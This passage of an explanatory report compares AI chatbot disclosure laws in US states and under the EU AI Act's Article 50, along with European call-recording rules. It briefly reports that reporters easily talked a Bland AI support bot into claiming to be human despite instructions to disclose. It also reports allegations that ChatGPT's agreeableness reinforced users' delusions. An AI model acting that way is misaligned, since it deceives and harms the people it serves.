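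Not disclosing an agent's identity also has risks. *Chatbots in Disguise* reports two laboratory experiments about complaints to a food delivery platform. Participants dealt with an agent identified as a chatbot, a ChatGPT-based agent or a human, or with one whose identity they weren't told. Only those who weren't told showed significant strategic behavior and lower satisfaction. The participants weren't waiting for real refunds, but the result suggests that a company could lose some goodwill by leaving customers to guess.

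## How do the AI disclosure rules of US states differ?

State AI disclosure laws differ most in what triggers them. Some apply only if a business intends to deceive people, while others apply if people could mistake a bot for a human, if a customer asks, or if the bot is selling something. Twelve states also have laws on companion chatbots, and several require companies to repeat the disclosure every few hours. When eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, they relied on general consumer protection law instead.

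### California's 2018 bot law

California's bot law took effect on 1 July 2019 and was the first of its kind in the country, according to Mondaq's *California's new bot law prohibits use of undeclared bots*. A business that deliberately misleads people about its bot's identity breaks the law only if it also means to deceive them about the content of the conversation. DLA Piper notes that such intentions "may often be hard to prove."

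Suppose a shoe shop calls its chatbot Emma and gives it a photograph of a woman. The shop may well want customers to think Emma is a person. But if everything the chatbot tells them about the shoes is true, the shop could argue that it hasn't deceived them about the content of the conversation, so the law doesn't apply.

California's bot law has no enforcement clause of its own and doesn't let individuals sue. Mondaq suggested that regulators and private plaintiffs might use the state's unfair competition law instead, but no public action under the bot law seems to be known in the seven years since it took effect. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), which analyzes a bill to strengthen the law, mentions no lawsuit or penalty. The committee wasn't compiling a list of cases, so this is weak evidence that there were none, but it did propose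 adding an enforcement clause.

AB 410 would have dropped the intent test. Under the committee's proposed amendments, any autonomous bot that people could reasonably mistake for a human would have had to identify itself at the start, whatever its purpose, and answer truthfully if asked. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that a rule covering all bots, not only deceptive ones, would violate the First Amendment. The committee called this debatable. It argued that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements because they burden speech less than restrictions do, and that a bot could still discuss anything as long as it said it was a bot. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of Oregon's recording law.

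Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, preferred the 2018 law's focus on malicious bots and worried about anonymity, since whistleblowers might one day use bots. The California Legislature's *AB 410* (2025) passed the Assembly, but a committee has held it since 29 August 2025. AB 1609, which uses a test of what a reasonable person would think, fills part of the gap, but only for large companies.

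### Maine and New Jersey

Maine applies a similar test to businesses of every size. Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) bars anyone from using a chatbot in trade or commerce in a way that "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into thinking it is human, unless they clearly tell the consumer that it isn't. The shoe shop would probably have to disclose that Emma is a bot, even if Emma was honest about the shoes. According to DLA Piper, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the bot misled or injured anyone.

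The Maine law covers spoken as well as written conversations, so it applies to a voice agent on the phone. It doesn't specify when or how often a business must make the disclosure. A one-sentence disclosure at the start of the conversation seems safest, since a customer who finds out after ordering has already acted on the belief that the agent was human.

The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2019) requires a clear disclosure "at the outset" whenever someone uses an online bot in connection with selling or advertising merchandise or real estate, or to win support in an election. The requirement applies even if the bot could not confuse anyone.

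The New Jersey rule is simpler to apply than Maine's but covers fewer conversations. A clothing shop's chatbot is helping to sell merchandise when a customer asks whether a coat comes in blue, but the law may not apply when a customer asks where her parcel is, because the sale is over. The law doesn't define "merchandise", so a company that sells phone plans or gym memberships can't be sure it is covered. Ordinary phone calls seem to fall outside the law because "online" means on a public website or app.

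### Utah makes the customer ask

Utah's general rule, set out in Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it only if the customer makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know whether she is dealing with a human or an AI. Asking "Are you a real person?" would clearly count, but a remark about how fast the replies arrive presumably wouldn't.

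This avoids telling people what they already know, which matters if nearly everyone recognizes a typed chatbot, as in the British experiment described earlier. But it does the least for the people who most need a disclosure, because a customer who is completely fooled by an artificial voice on the phone has no reason to ask about it.

Utah is stricter with people in occupations that need a state license or certification, such as therapists. They must prominently disclose generative AI in "high-risk" interactions even if nobody asks. These include collecting health, financial or biometric data, and giving personal advice that someone could reasonably rely on for an important decision. They must make the disclosure aloud at the start of a spoken interaction, or in writing before a written one.

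A business can also avoid the question of what counts as asking by having its AI clearly identify itself at the outset and throughout the interaction. Utah doesn't generally require this notice, but it won't take enforcement action over a missing disclosure if the AI gives it.

Under Utah's statute, a business cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the unlawful statement. A company whose chatbot falsely tells a customer "I'm human" is responsible for that statement even if no employee wrote it. The rule covers only systems that produce unscripted, human-like answers, not menus of prewritten replies.

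### What happened in Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The original would have required companies to disclose some AI interactions unless the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonable person. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the original's start date, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). Lists of state laws from early 2026 may therefore include a Colorado rule that never took effect.

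The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), concerns decisions more than conversations. From 1 January 2027, a company must give notice before it uses AI to materially influence a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. A prominent link or posted notice near the transaction is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the AI's role within 30 days, and the person can ask for human review, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

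So a bank must give notice if its human loan officer relies on an AI's credit score, even if the customer never talks to a machine. A chatbot that tells people when the branch opens isn't covered if nobody markets it or sets it up to make such decisions and its terms of use forbid using its answers to make them.

But fifteen days later, Polis signed a separate law on conversational AI. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), operators of publicly available systems that primarily simulate human conversation must tell users that they are dealing with AI. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026) describes this disclosure as repetitive and responsive, meaning that operators must make it more than once and when a user's behavior calls for it. These duties also begin on 1 January 2027.

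### The twelve companion chatbot laws

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve state laws on conversational AI. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026. Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington had passed laws that take effect later, mostly in 2027. The paper lists Connecticut's law as taking effect in 2027 too, but Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* gives the date as 1 October 2026.

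All twelve laws require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that these duties fall on whoever offers the chatbot to the public. A startup that builds a virtual girlfriend on OpenAI's language model therefore has to make the disclosure itself.

Most of the laws cover only systems that seem human and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Tobey and colleagues read the laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska as covering any bot that simulates human conversation, but Eichen and Leong leave Connecticut out of this group.

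Even the narrower definitions vary. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) contrasts California's SB 243, which defines chatbots by their capabilities, with New York's 2025 law, which defines them by their behavior. New York's definition covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a dialogue about the user's personal life. A general-purpose assistant that could form a relationship with a user but never starts one might be covered in California and not in New York.

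Every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots used for business purposes such as customer service. The exemption matters most in the five states with broad definitions, where a bank's help bot would otherwise need the same safeguards as a virtual friend. But a chatbot can provide both customer service and companionship. For example, a clothing shop's assistant might remember a customer's wedding, ask how the marriage is going and suggest a dress for the anniversary. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that many bills don't specify whether an exemption depends on a chatbot's primary purpose, so it is unclear whether such an assistant would be exempt.

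### How often must a companion repeat itself?

Washington, Connecticut and New York require a disclosure at the start of an interaction and again every three hours if it continues, according to Wiley Connect. Under New York's law, the disclosure also need not be given more than once per day. This limit presumably applies to the opening notice, because otherwise the three-hour rule would have no effect. Washington and Connecticut require hourly reminders for minors.

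In Washington, an adult who chats from 6:00 to 9:30 in the evening should see a notice at 6:00 and another at 9:00. A 15-year-old chatting for the same period should see four, at 6:00, 7:00, 8:00 and 9:00. Most people who open the app for ten minutes will see only the first notice.

Repeating the disclosure makes more sense for a companion than for a support bot. Someone who knows at the start that she is talking to software could still, after hours of affectionate conversation, begin treating it as a person who cares about her. But a label she has seen every evening for months may not interrupt that feeling. The recurring notices may also face legal challenges, since the Future of Privacy Forum notes that they raise questions about compelled speech.

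### Forbidding a bot to claim it is human

A chatbot that displays an AI label can still tell users it is human. Tobey and colleagues say Washington's law goes furthest of the twelve laws because it requires companies to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user. Several other states forbid such claims only to minors.

It is unclear how Washington's ban applies to fiction. An adult might ask a companion chatbot to play a ship's captain, and the captain might say he was born in Bristol. The user knows this is a game, but the statement, taken literally, is a claim to be human. A company could reasonably let the chatbot stay in character unless the user sincerely asks what it is.

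New York went further for children on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law banning a dozen "unsafe" companion features for users under 18. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) reports that the banned behavior includes suggesting that the chatbot is a real person with emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with the child. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

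New York's 2025 law requires a notice, but its new law prohibits certain conduct, so a company can't comply with it just by labeling the chatbot. The company also has to work out which users are children. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that providers must offer several ways of checking age, including at least one that doesn't rely on government identification.

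Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the banned categories are broad or undefined, making it hard to tell "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." If a 12-year-old says she got a part in the school play and a chatbot answers "I'm so happy for you!", that stock polite reply also suggests that the chatbot has emotions. A regulator would probably not sue over one such reply, but might sue over thousands of them from an app designed to be a child's best friend.

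### Who can enforce these laws, and for how much?

States mostly leave enforcement to public officials, but three of the companion laws let users sue.

| Law | Who can act | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 bot law | No enforcement clause and no private suits | None specified |
| California, AB 1609 | Public prosecutors | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 for each later violation |
| California, SB 243 (companions) | Users with an "injury in fact" | $1,000 per violation |
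| Colorado, SB 26-189 (decisions) | Attorney general only | Set by general consumer law |
| Maine | Set by general consumer law | Set by general consumer law |
| New Jersey | State | $2,500, then $5,000, then $10,000 for each later offense |
| New York, 2025 (companions) | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
| New York, 2026 (minors) | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 |
| Oregon, SB 1546 (companions) | Users with an "ascertainable loss" | Damages |
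| Utah | Division of Consumer Protection | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Washington (companions) | Attorney general and users | Set by general consumer law |

Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) gives the $25,000 figure and adds that the law creates a website where New Yorkers can file complaints. Levy reports that a court could also shut down a chatbot or order its operator to destroy data. The bill for Colorado's conversational AI law, as it stood before the General Assembly in spring 2026, set a penalty of $1,000 per violation, enforceable by the attorney general.

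Maine's law takes its penalties from the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act. Private suits may be possible, since the Maine Legislature's fiscal note on the bill, *An Act to Ensure Transparency in Consumer Transactions Involving Artificial Intelligence*, projected a few additional civil cases.

How a state counts violations can matter more than the amount for each one. Suppose a software fault removes a chatbot's AI label for ten days, during which 100 people each have one conversation with it. If every conversation is a separate offense, a New Jersey shop would owe $2,500 for the first, $5,000 for the second and $10,000 for each of the other 98, or $987,500 in total. A companion app in New York would owe at most $15,000 for each of the ten days, or $150,000. With 100,000 users, the New Jersey total would rise to almost $1 billion, while New York's maximum would stay the same. New Jersey's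 statute doesn't specify whether each conversation counts separately, and a judge would surely hesitate to impose a penalty that large for a missing label.

Private suits under the disclosure laws are weaker than those under California's recording law, which lets a plaintiff recover $5,000 without proving harm. A user in California must show an injury before claiming the $1,000 under SB 243. Oregon's requirement of an "ascertainable loss" may be harder to meet. Someone who paid $15 a month for a companion she believed was human could cite the subscription fees, but someone who used a free app and felt humiliated might have no measurable loss.

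### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violent attacks. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for different age groups and that no system can be perfect.

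Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) reports that the suits rest on state consumer protection laws. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska had already passed chatbot laws, but those don't take effect until 2027. General consumer law was already available, and it also suits these allegations better. Iowa's attorney general accused ChatGPT of posing as a "fake friend," but most of the alleged harm, such as harm from bad medical advice, would have happened even if every user had known that ChatGPT was an AI.

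Other officials have done the same. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) describes Pennsylvania's action against the companion company Character.AI as a leading example. Attorneys general have focused especially on chatbots that present themselves as substitutes for doctors, lawyers or other licensed professionals. A chatbot that says it is a licensed therapist misleads people about its qualifications even if it also discloses that it is an AI.

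General consumer law also covers some of the gaps between disclosure statutes, but a prosecutor relying on it has to prove in each case that customers wouldn't expect a chatbot and that knowing about it would affect what they do. New Jersey's attorney general would only have to show that a bot was selling merchandise without a notice.

### Two chatbots in five states

Suppose a clothing retailer with $600 million in annual revenue uses a generative AI chatbot to answer support questions on its website, and some customers mistake it for a person. Suppose also that a startup sells subscriptions to an AI companion app. Both companies serve adults in California, Maine, Utah, Washington and Texas, and every state law signed by early December 2026 is in force.

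The retailer's duties would be roughly as follows.

| State | What the support chatbot must say | When | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | That it isn't human | During the chat, in writing | Public prosecutors |
| Maine | That it isn't human | No set time | State, perhaps customers |
| Utah | That it is generative AI and not human | When a customer clearly asks | Division of Consumer Protection |
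| Washington | Nothing specific, since the companion law exempts customer service | If silence would be deceptive | State or customers, under general consumer law |
| Texas | Nothing specific | If silence would be deceptive | State, perhaps customers, under general consumer law |

Texas isn't among the twelve states with companion laws, and DLA Piper's January 2026 list of commercial chatbot laws doesn't include it either. Deceptive sales practices are still illegal there, however. If the retailer's chatbot told a Texan that it was a human stylist who had tried on the coat, the state could argue that this was ordinary sales deception.

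The companion app has more to do in California and Washington, but possibly no more than the retailer in the other three states.

| State | What the companion app must say | When | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | That it is an AI | At least if users could mistake it for a human | Injured users |
| Maine | That it isn't human, if users could be misled | No set time | State, perhaps users |
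| Utah | That it is generative AI and not human | When a user clearly asks | Division of Consumer Protection |
| Washington | That it is an AI and not human, and it must never claim otherwise | At the start and every three hours | State or users |
| Texas | Nothing specific | If silence would be deceptive | State, perhaps users, under general consumer law |

The Maine and Utah entries are based on the assumption that a paid subscription makes the conversations part of trade or a consumer transaction, which seems likely but isn't certain. Utah has a separate disclosure law for mental health chatbots, which might apply if the companion offered something like therapy.

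### Could one notice satisfy every state?

One notice would probably be enough for the retailer, which could open every chat with "You're chatting with an AI bot, not a human" and keep that sentence at the top of the window. The wording matters slightly because the statutes use different terms. California's 2018 law and New Jersey's both refer to a "bot," while Maine's requires a business to tell consumers that they aren't engaging with a human. Utah accepts any of several phrases but protects the business only if the disclosure continues throughout the interaction, so the sentence has to stay on screen.

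No state prohibits a business from disclosing its AI too early or too often, so the retailer can follow the strictest rule everywhere. Under AB 1609, it would still have to give Californians a way to reach a human, so a notice alone wouldn't be enough there.

Disclosure is harder on a phone call because a voice agent can't keep a label on the screen, and repeating "I'm an AI" every minute would irritate callers. The retailer could instead disclose the AI at the start of the call and have the agent answer truthfully whenever a caller asks if it is one. That would comply with Utah's basic rule without relying on the state's special protection.

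The companion app could use the same sentence at the start of each conversation and repeat it every three hours. If it couldn't reliably identify minors, it could repeat the notice hourly for everybody, though this would irritate some adults. This would cover the notices that these five states require and most of what the other companion laws add.

But a notice wouldn't satisfy Washington's ban on claiming to be human, or New York's new law if the startup expanded there and accepted children. To comply, the startup must control what its chatbot says in millions of unscripted conversations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described how hard this can be. In 2024, *Wired* reporters tested a customer service bot from Bland AI in a mock call from a dermatology office. The bot had instructions to disclose that it was an AI, but the reporters easily persuaded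 it to say it was human.

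## How has Europe handled recording consent and AI disclosure?

European countries disagree about secret recording much as American states do. Secretly recording your own phone call can bring up to three years in prison in Germany, while in Spain the recording itself is generally legal. EU law requires businesses to tell people about recording but doesn't settle whether the other person has to agree. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act provides a single set of rules on AI disclosure, which has applied in all 27 member states since 2 August 2026. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and some countries had not appointed theirs a few weeks before that date.

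### Recording in Germany, France, Spain and Denmark

Section 201 of the German Criminal Code, which the University of Kassel publishes in English, makes it a crime to record another person's private speech without authorization, even for someone taking part in the conversation. Cross Channel Lawyers' *Recording phone or video calls without all-party consent is a criminal offence* warns foreign journalists that even open recording is illegal unless the speaker is addressing the public or everyone consents. In Massachusetts, Michael Hyde could have legally recorded the police by holding his tape recorder in plain sight, but in Germany a visible recorder isn't enough by itself.

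French law depends more on what people say. Article 226-1 of the Criminal Code, reproduced in CHU Nîmes' *Textes de loi*, prohibits recording words spoken privately or confidentially without the speaker's consent. The penalty is a year in prison and a fine of €45,000. According to UNJF, a French online law course, the offense can take place anywhere, including in public, because it depends on the nature of the words. Secretly recording a call about train times might therefore be legal.

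In France, a person who records words that turn out not to be private may still be punished for the attempt. AP-HP's *Cour de cassation, chambre criminelle, 15 février 2011, n°10-82.808* summarizes the case of a dental surgeon whom an appeals court had acquitted because the recorded words were neither private nor confidential. France's highest criminal court overturned the acquittal, saying the lower court should have considered whether setting up the recording was a punishable attempt.

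France also has a clause much like Washington State's. If someone records openly, and the others could have objected but didn't, the law presumes that they consented. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 17430*, Alain Suguenot, a member of parliament, complained that companies were getting around article 226-1 by telling customers that a call might be recorded and then always recording it. The clause may not fully protect those companies, since it covers only people who were able to object. A caller can't object to a prerecorded message, although she can hang up or complain to the agent who answers.

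Spain and Denmark let participants record their own conversations. Spain's Constitutional Court held in 1984 that the constitutional secrecy of communications protects a conversation from outsiders, so a participant doesn't violate it merely by recording. Publishing an intimate conversation could still violate the other speaker's privacy. Section 263 of the Danish Criminal Code prohibits secretly recording conversations between other people. The Michigan Court of Appeals read Michigan law the same way in *Sullivan v. Gray*.

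| Country | Whose consent? | Source of the rule | Maximum penalty for a participant who records secretly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | All parties | Criminal Code, section 201 | Three years in prison |
| France | All parties, if the words are private or confidential | Criminal Code, article 226-1 | One year in prison and €45,000 |
| Spain | One party | Constitutional Court, 1984 | None for the recording alone |
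| Denmark | One party | Criminal Code, section 263 | None for the recording alone |

### Why EU law left the split in place

The EU has had common rules on the confidentiality of phone calls for decades, but they are in a directive, which sets goals that each member state must meet through its own laws. Article 5(1) of the 2002 ePrivacy Directive requires states to prohibit "persons other than users" from listening to, tapping or storing communications without the consent of the users concerned.

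The people on a call count as users of the service, so the directive mainly protects them from outsiders. Spain lets participants record and still complies with the directive, while Germany can punish participants as well as outsiders for recording. The Federal Wiretap Act has a similar effect in the United States.

Article 5(2) exempts any "legally authorised recording" that a business makes in the course of lawful practice as evidence of a commercial transaction or other business communication. For example, a broker might record phone orders in case a client later disputes one. But some other law has to authorize the recording, so a German broker couldn't answer a charge under section 201 by citing Article 5(2) alone.

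The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is more uniform because a regulation binds businesses directly. A recording of an identifiable customer is personal data, so a company needs one of the legal bases the GDPR lists. It must also tell the customer who is recording her, why, and how long it will keep the recording or how it will decide that. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activities, so it generally doesn't cover a Spaniard who records her landlord for her own use.

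Consent is only one of the GDPR's legal bases for recording a call, and it is harder to obtain than in most American all-party states. It requires a clear affirmative act, and silence or inactivity doesn't count, so a customer who stays on the line after an announcement arguably hasn't consented. The company could ask her to say yes or press a key. It could instead rely on a legitimate interest, such as training its staff, but it must then weigh that interest against hers and consider any objection she makes.

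Denmark's criminal law requires only one party's consent to record a call, so a company can record its own calls with customers. But data protection law can still require the customer's consent. In 2019 the Danish data protection authority ordered the telephone company TDC to stop recording customer calls for training until it could obtain the customers' consent.

In the EU, a business must inform the people it records, even in countries that let participants record secretly. Countries differ mainly in whether the business also needs those people's agreement and in what counts as agreement.

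### When recording is compulsory

MiFID II, an EU directive on financial markets that has applied since January 2018, requires investment firms to record phone conversations about client orders, including conversations that were meant to lead to an order but didn't. They must keep the recordings for five years, or up to seven if a regulator asks.

Under MiFID II, a firm must notify clients before recording them, and it may not take phone orders from anyone it hasn't notified. One notification can cover all later calls, and the directive doesn't require clients to consent to each recording. Clients who dislike being recorded can place orders in other ways, such as by email or at a meeting that the firm documents.

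The Atlanta brokerage in *Kearney* chose to tape its clients, but a Paris brokerage that takes orders by phone today must record the calls and tell its clients that it is doing so. A firm can comply even in Germany, because the legal duty to record provides the authorization that section 201 requires.

### Article 50 regulates the company that builds the chatbot

Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the current text of Article 50. Paragraph 1 requires "providers" of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. A provider is a company or other body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it to use under its own name. It doesn't have to be based in the EU.

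Suppose a shoe shop in Lyon subscribes to a software company's ready-made chatbot. The software company is the provider, so it must build in the notice. If the shop instead commissions its own chatbot and runs it under its own name, the shop is the provider. American disclosure rules mostly apply to whoever uses the bot or offers it to the public. Under Maine's law, for example, the shop would be responsible in both cases.

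Regulating the provider is efficient because one software company can add a notice to the chatbots of thousands of shops. But Article 50(1) places no matching duty on a shop that buys a chatbot and hides the notice. EU consumer law may fill that gap because it prohibits misleading omissions. National law may also fill it, since Article 50(6) preserves other transparency duties that member states impose on "deployers", the businesses that use AI systems.

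The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit the duty to AI systems that communicate directly with a person in a two-way exchange. An out-of-office email isn't covered. Software that suggests answers to a human agent isn't covered either, because the customer is still talking to the agent. If an AI writes the messages and an employee could step in but usually doesn't, the customer must be told they are talking to an AI.

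The European Commission says AI agents that act for someone must disclose whom they represent as well as that they are artificial. An agent phoning a restaurant would have to say something like "I'm an AI assistant calling for Maria Lopez." Google's Duplex gave roughly that information in 2018, but called the person a "client". If a provider can't predict whether its agent will interact with people, it must design the agent to identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely.

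### What counts as obvious?

A provider doesn't have to give notice if, under the circumstances, the use of AI is obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect." The phrase comes from EU consumer law, where it describes the average consumer.

Under the guidelines, the provider first works out who is likely to use the system, including people it isn't aimed at, and then considers what an average member of that group would notice. A robotic voice makes the AI more obvious, and a human profile picture makes it less obvious. The European Commission wants the exception to apply only when there is "almost no doubt left" and gives these examples, among others.

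| Obvious, so no notice needed | Not obvious, so notice needed |
|---|---|
| A coding assistant available only to professional developers | A helpdesk chatbot whose replies users may take for a human's |
| An internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI | A robotic pet that looks and behaves much like a real animal |
| A diagnostic tool for trained health professionals | A realistic avatar or voice in virtual reality |
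| A computer-controlled character in a single-player game, if every player can tell | |

Nearly all the obvious cases involve specialists, trained staff or products that are unlikely to confuse users. If children, elderly people or people with little experience of AI could use a system and might not recognize it as AI, the provider can't rely on the exception. Most chatbots on public websites will therefore need a notice, even if most of their users would recognize them as AI without one.

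This reading seems stricter than the text of Article 50. Since nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment recognized the chatbot without a label, a provider could argue that it is now obvious to any reasonably observant person that a text chatbot is an AI. The guidelines already address part of this argument by noting that people can know chatbots exist without recognizing the one they are talking to, and that AI systems are becoming harder to recognize as they write and speak more like humans.

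The provider's argument is weaker for voice agents, which are probably harder to recognize as AI than typed chatbots. The introductory text of the AI Act also asks providers to consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, so the argument is weaker for products that children use, such as homework helpers, whose average user isn't an observant adult.

The guidelines aren't binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, providers would be unwise to rely on a looser reading. Commenting on the draft guidelines in *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, the Irish law firm William Fry predicted that national authorities would follow the guidelines closely and would need to justify any departure.

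### Undercover agents and police hotlines

Article 50(1) exempts AI systems from its disclosure requirement if the law authorizes them to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, as long as safeguards protect other people's rights. Under this exemption, the police could use an AI undercover agent to talk to suspects online without disclosing that it is AI.

The exemption doesn't cover systems that the public uses to report crimes. A police chatbot that takes a statement from a burglary victim must disclose that it is an AI, and so must a bank's automated fraud hotline. Under the guidelines, the exemption also depends on how a system is used in each case, so a police force that uses the same software for undercover work and for answering public inquiries must tell the people making inquiries that they are dealing with an AI.

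### When and how to tell people

Article 50(5) of the EU AI Act requires the disclosure to be clear and distinguishable, and to reach people "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure." This applies to each person, so a new caller must be told even if earlier callers were. The European Commission recommends at least one notice at the start of each session.

For phone calls, the guidelines recommend a spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant." A distinctive tone can support the statement but can't replace it. In 1947, by contrast, the FCC preferred a tone to spoken words for disclosing recording.

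A company also can't rely solely on a notice in its terms and conditions, on calling the chatbot an "assistant", or on a general statement that its website uses AI. Telling people that a system "uses LLMs" isn't enough either, since many won't know what the abbreviation means.

One prominent notice will usually do, but the guidelines say periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier situations, such as AI companions, conversations with children, health or financial advice, and complaint handling. A voice agent dealing with a wrong charge on a bill might therefore need to remind the customer during a long call. The guidelines set no interval and warn against giving so many notices that people stop paying attention to them, so each provider has to decide how often to give reminders.

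A provider must also make sure that the AI says it is an AI when someone asks or seems confused about what it is. The guidelines combine three triggers that American states tend to use separately: the start of a conversation, a direct question and a likelihood of confusion. A chatbot that says "I'm human" when asked would not comply in Europe, even if a banner identified it as an AI.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

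The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 50 began to apply. Its text on EUR-Lex postpones many of the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, partly because member states were late in setting up their authorities. The law didn't postpone the Article 50 duty to tell people they are talking to an AI, although the same authorities enforce much of it.

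The only extra time under Article 50 is for a different duty, putting machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Providers whose systems were already on the market got until 2 December 2026 to add them. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that everything else in the article has applied since 2 August. Chatbots already on the market therefore had to start identifying themselves that day, only 13 days after the guidelines came out on 20 July.

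The Omnibus also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The office is now the only enforcer for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and for AI built into the online platforms and search engines that the EU has designated as very large. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own models, so the AI Office would be responsible for it. If a Spanish software company used one of those models to build a furniture shop's chatbot, a Spanish authority would normally be responsible.

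### Fines and complaints

The maximum fine for violating Article 50 is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, it is whichever is lower. A retail group with a turnover of €2 billion that built its own chatbot could be fined up to €60 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €300,000.

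These amounts are maximums, and each member state writes its own rules on penalties, which may include warnings. The AI Office can also order a company under its supervision to stop breaking the rules, and charge it up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it disobeys.

Anyone can complain to an authority about a missing notice, but Article 50 doesn't entitle them to a fixed sum like CIPA's $5,000. A separate EU directive lets approved consumer organizations sue on behalf of consumers over violations of the AI Act. This is closer to a class action, but an organization has to take up the case, and the directive sets no amount per violation.

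### Which authorities were ready?

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, a year before Article 50 applied. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) reported that in March 2026 the European Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries. By 17 June, nine countries had designated both types of authority the act requires, 12 had made partial progress and six had designated none, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

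Those figures somewhat understate how many countries could enforce Article 50. One of the two types of authority, the notifying authority, oversees the bodies that certify high-risk AI and has no role in chatbot notices. Some of the 12 countries may already have had the other type, a market surveillance authority, which enforces Article 50. On 1 September, a month after the duty began to apply, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) still described member states as "actively structuring" their arrangements.

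*Who Oversees AI in the EU* found that some member states' draft plans divide market surveillance among several authorities. A bank's chatbot and a toy company's chatbot in the same city might then have different supervisors.

By early December 2026 the duty had applied for only four months. That is little time for an authority to investigate a complaint, hear the company's side and impose a fine, so nobody can yet judge from decided cases how strictly Europe will enforce the duty.

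### Will one text produce one practice?

The GDPR is a useful test because it is also a single text that national authorities enforce. When a company operates in several countries, the authority where it has its main EU office usually leads the case. The others can object to its draft decision, and if they can't agree, a board of all the authorities decides.

The Irish authority led an investigation into whether WhatsApp had properly told people what it did with their data. It planned a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Several other authorities objected that this was too low, and the board told Ireland to reconsider. The final fine, in September 2021, was €225 million, at least four and a half times what Ireland had proposed. All the authorities were applying the same text to the same facts, and the case was about transparency, as Article 50 cases will be.

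One contested case can't show how often authorities disagree, and disputes that reach the board are unusual by definition. But the EU has since passed new procedural rules for cross-border GDPR cases, which suggests lawmakers weren't satisfied with how authorities were cooperating.

Enforcement of Article 50 will probably be uneven in a different way. A market surveillance authority handles products on its own national market, wherever the provider is based, so one slow authority can't delay cases for the whole EU. The AI Office will also handle many of the best-known chatbots itself. If a national authority suspects one of them of breaking the rules, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will.

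Differences between countries are likely to be larger for chatbots that smaller companies build on someone else's model. An active authority might fine a software company for a notice that the authority in a neighboring country never checks. Even so, the company has good reason to sell the same compliant chatbot everywhere, because a separate version without the notice for countries with inactive authorities would save it almost nothing. But if it lets each shop that uses the chatbot switch the notice off, practice could vary a great deal.

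The guidelines should also reduce the differences. In *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, explains Article 50(1) to local providers and calls the guidelines "of key importance" to them and to the authorities. The ePrivacy Directive left member states free to write different recording laws, but Article 50 gives them common wording for the basic duty. Most disagreements will therefore be about how to apply it and how strictly to enforce it.

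### Article 50 and Washington's chatbot law

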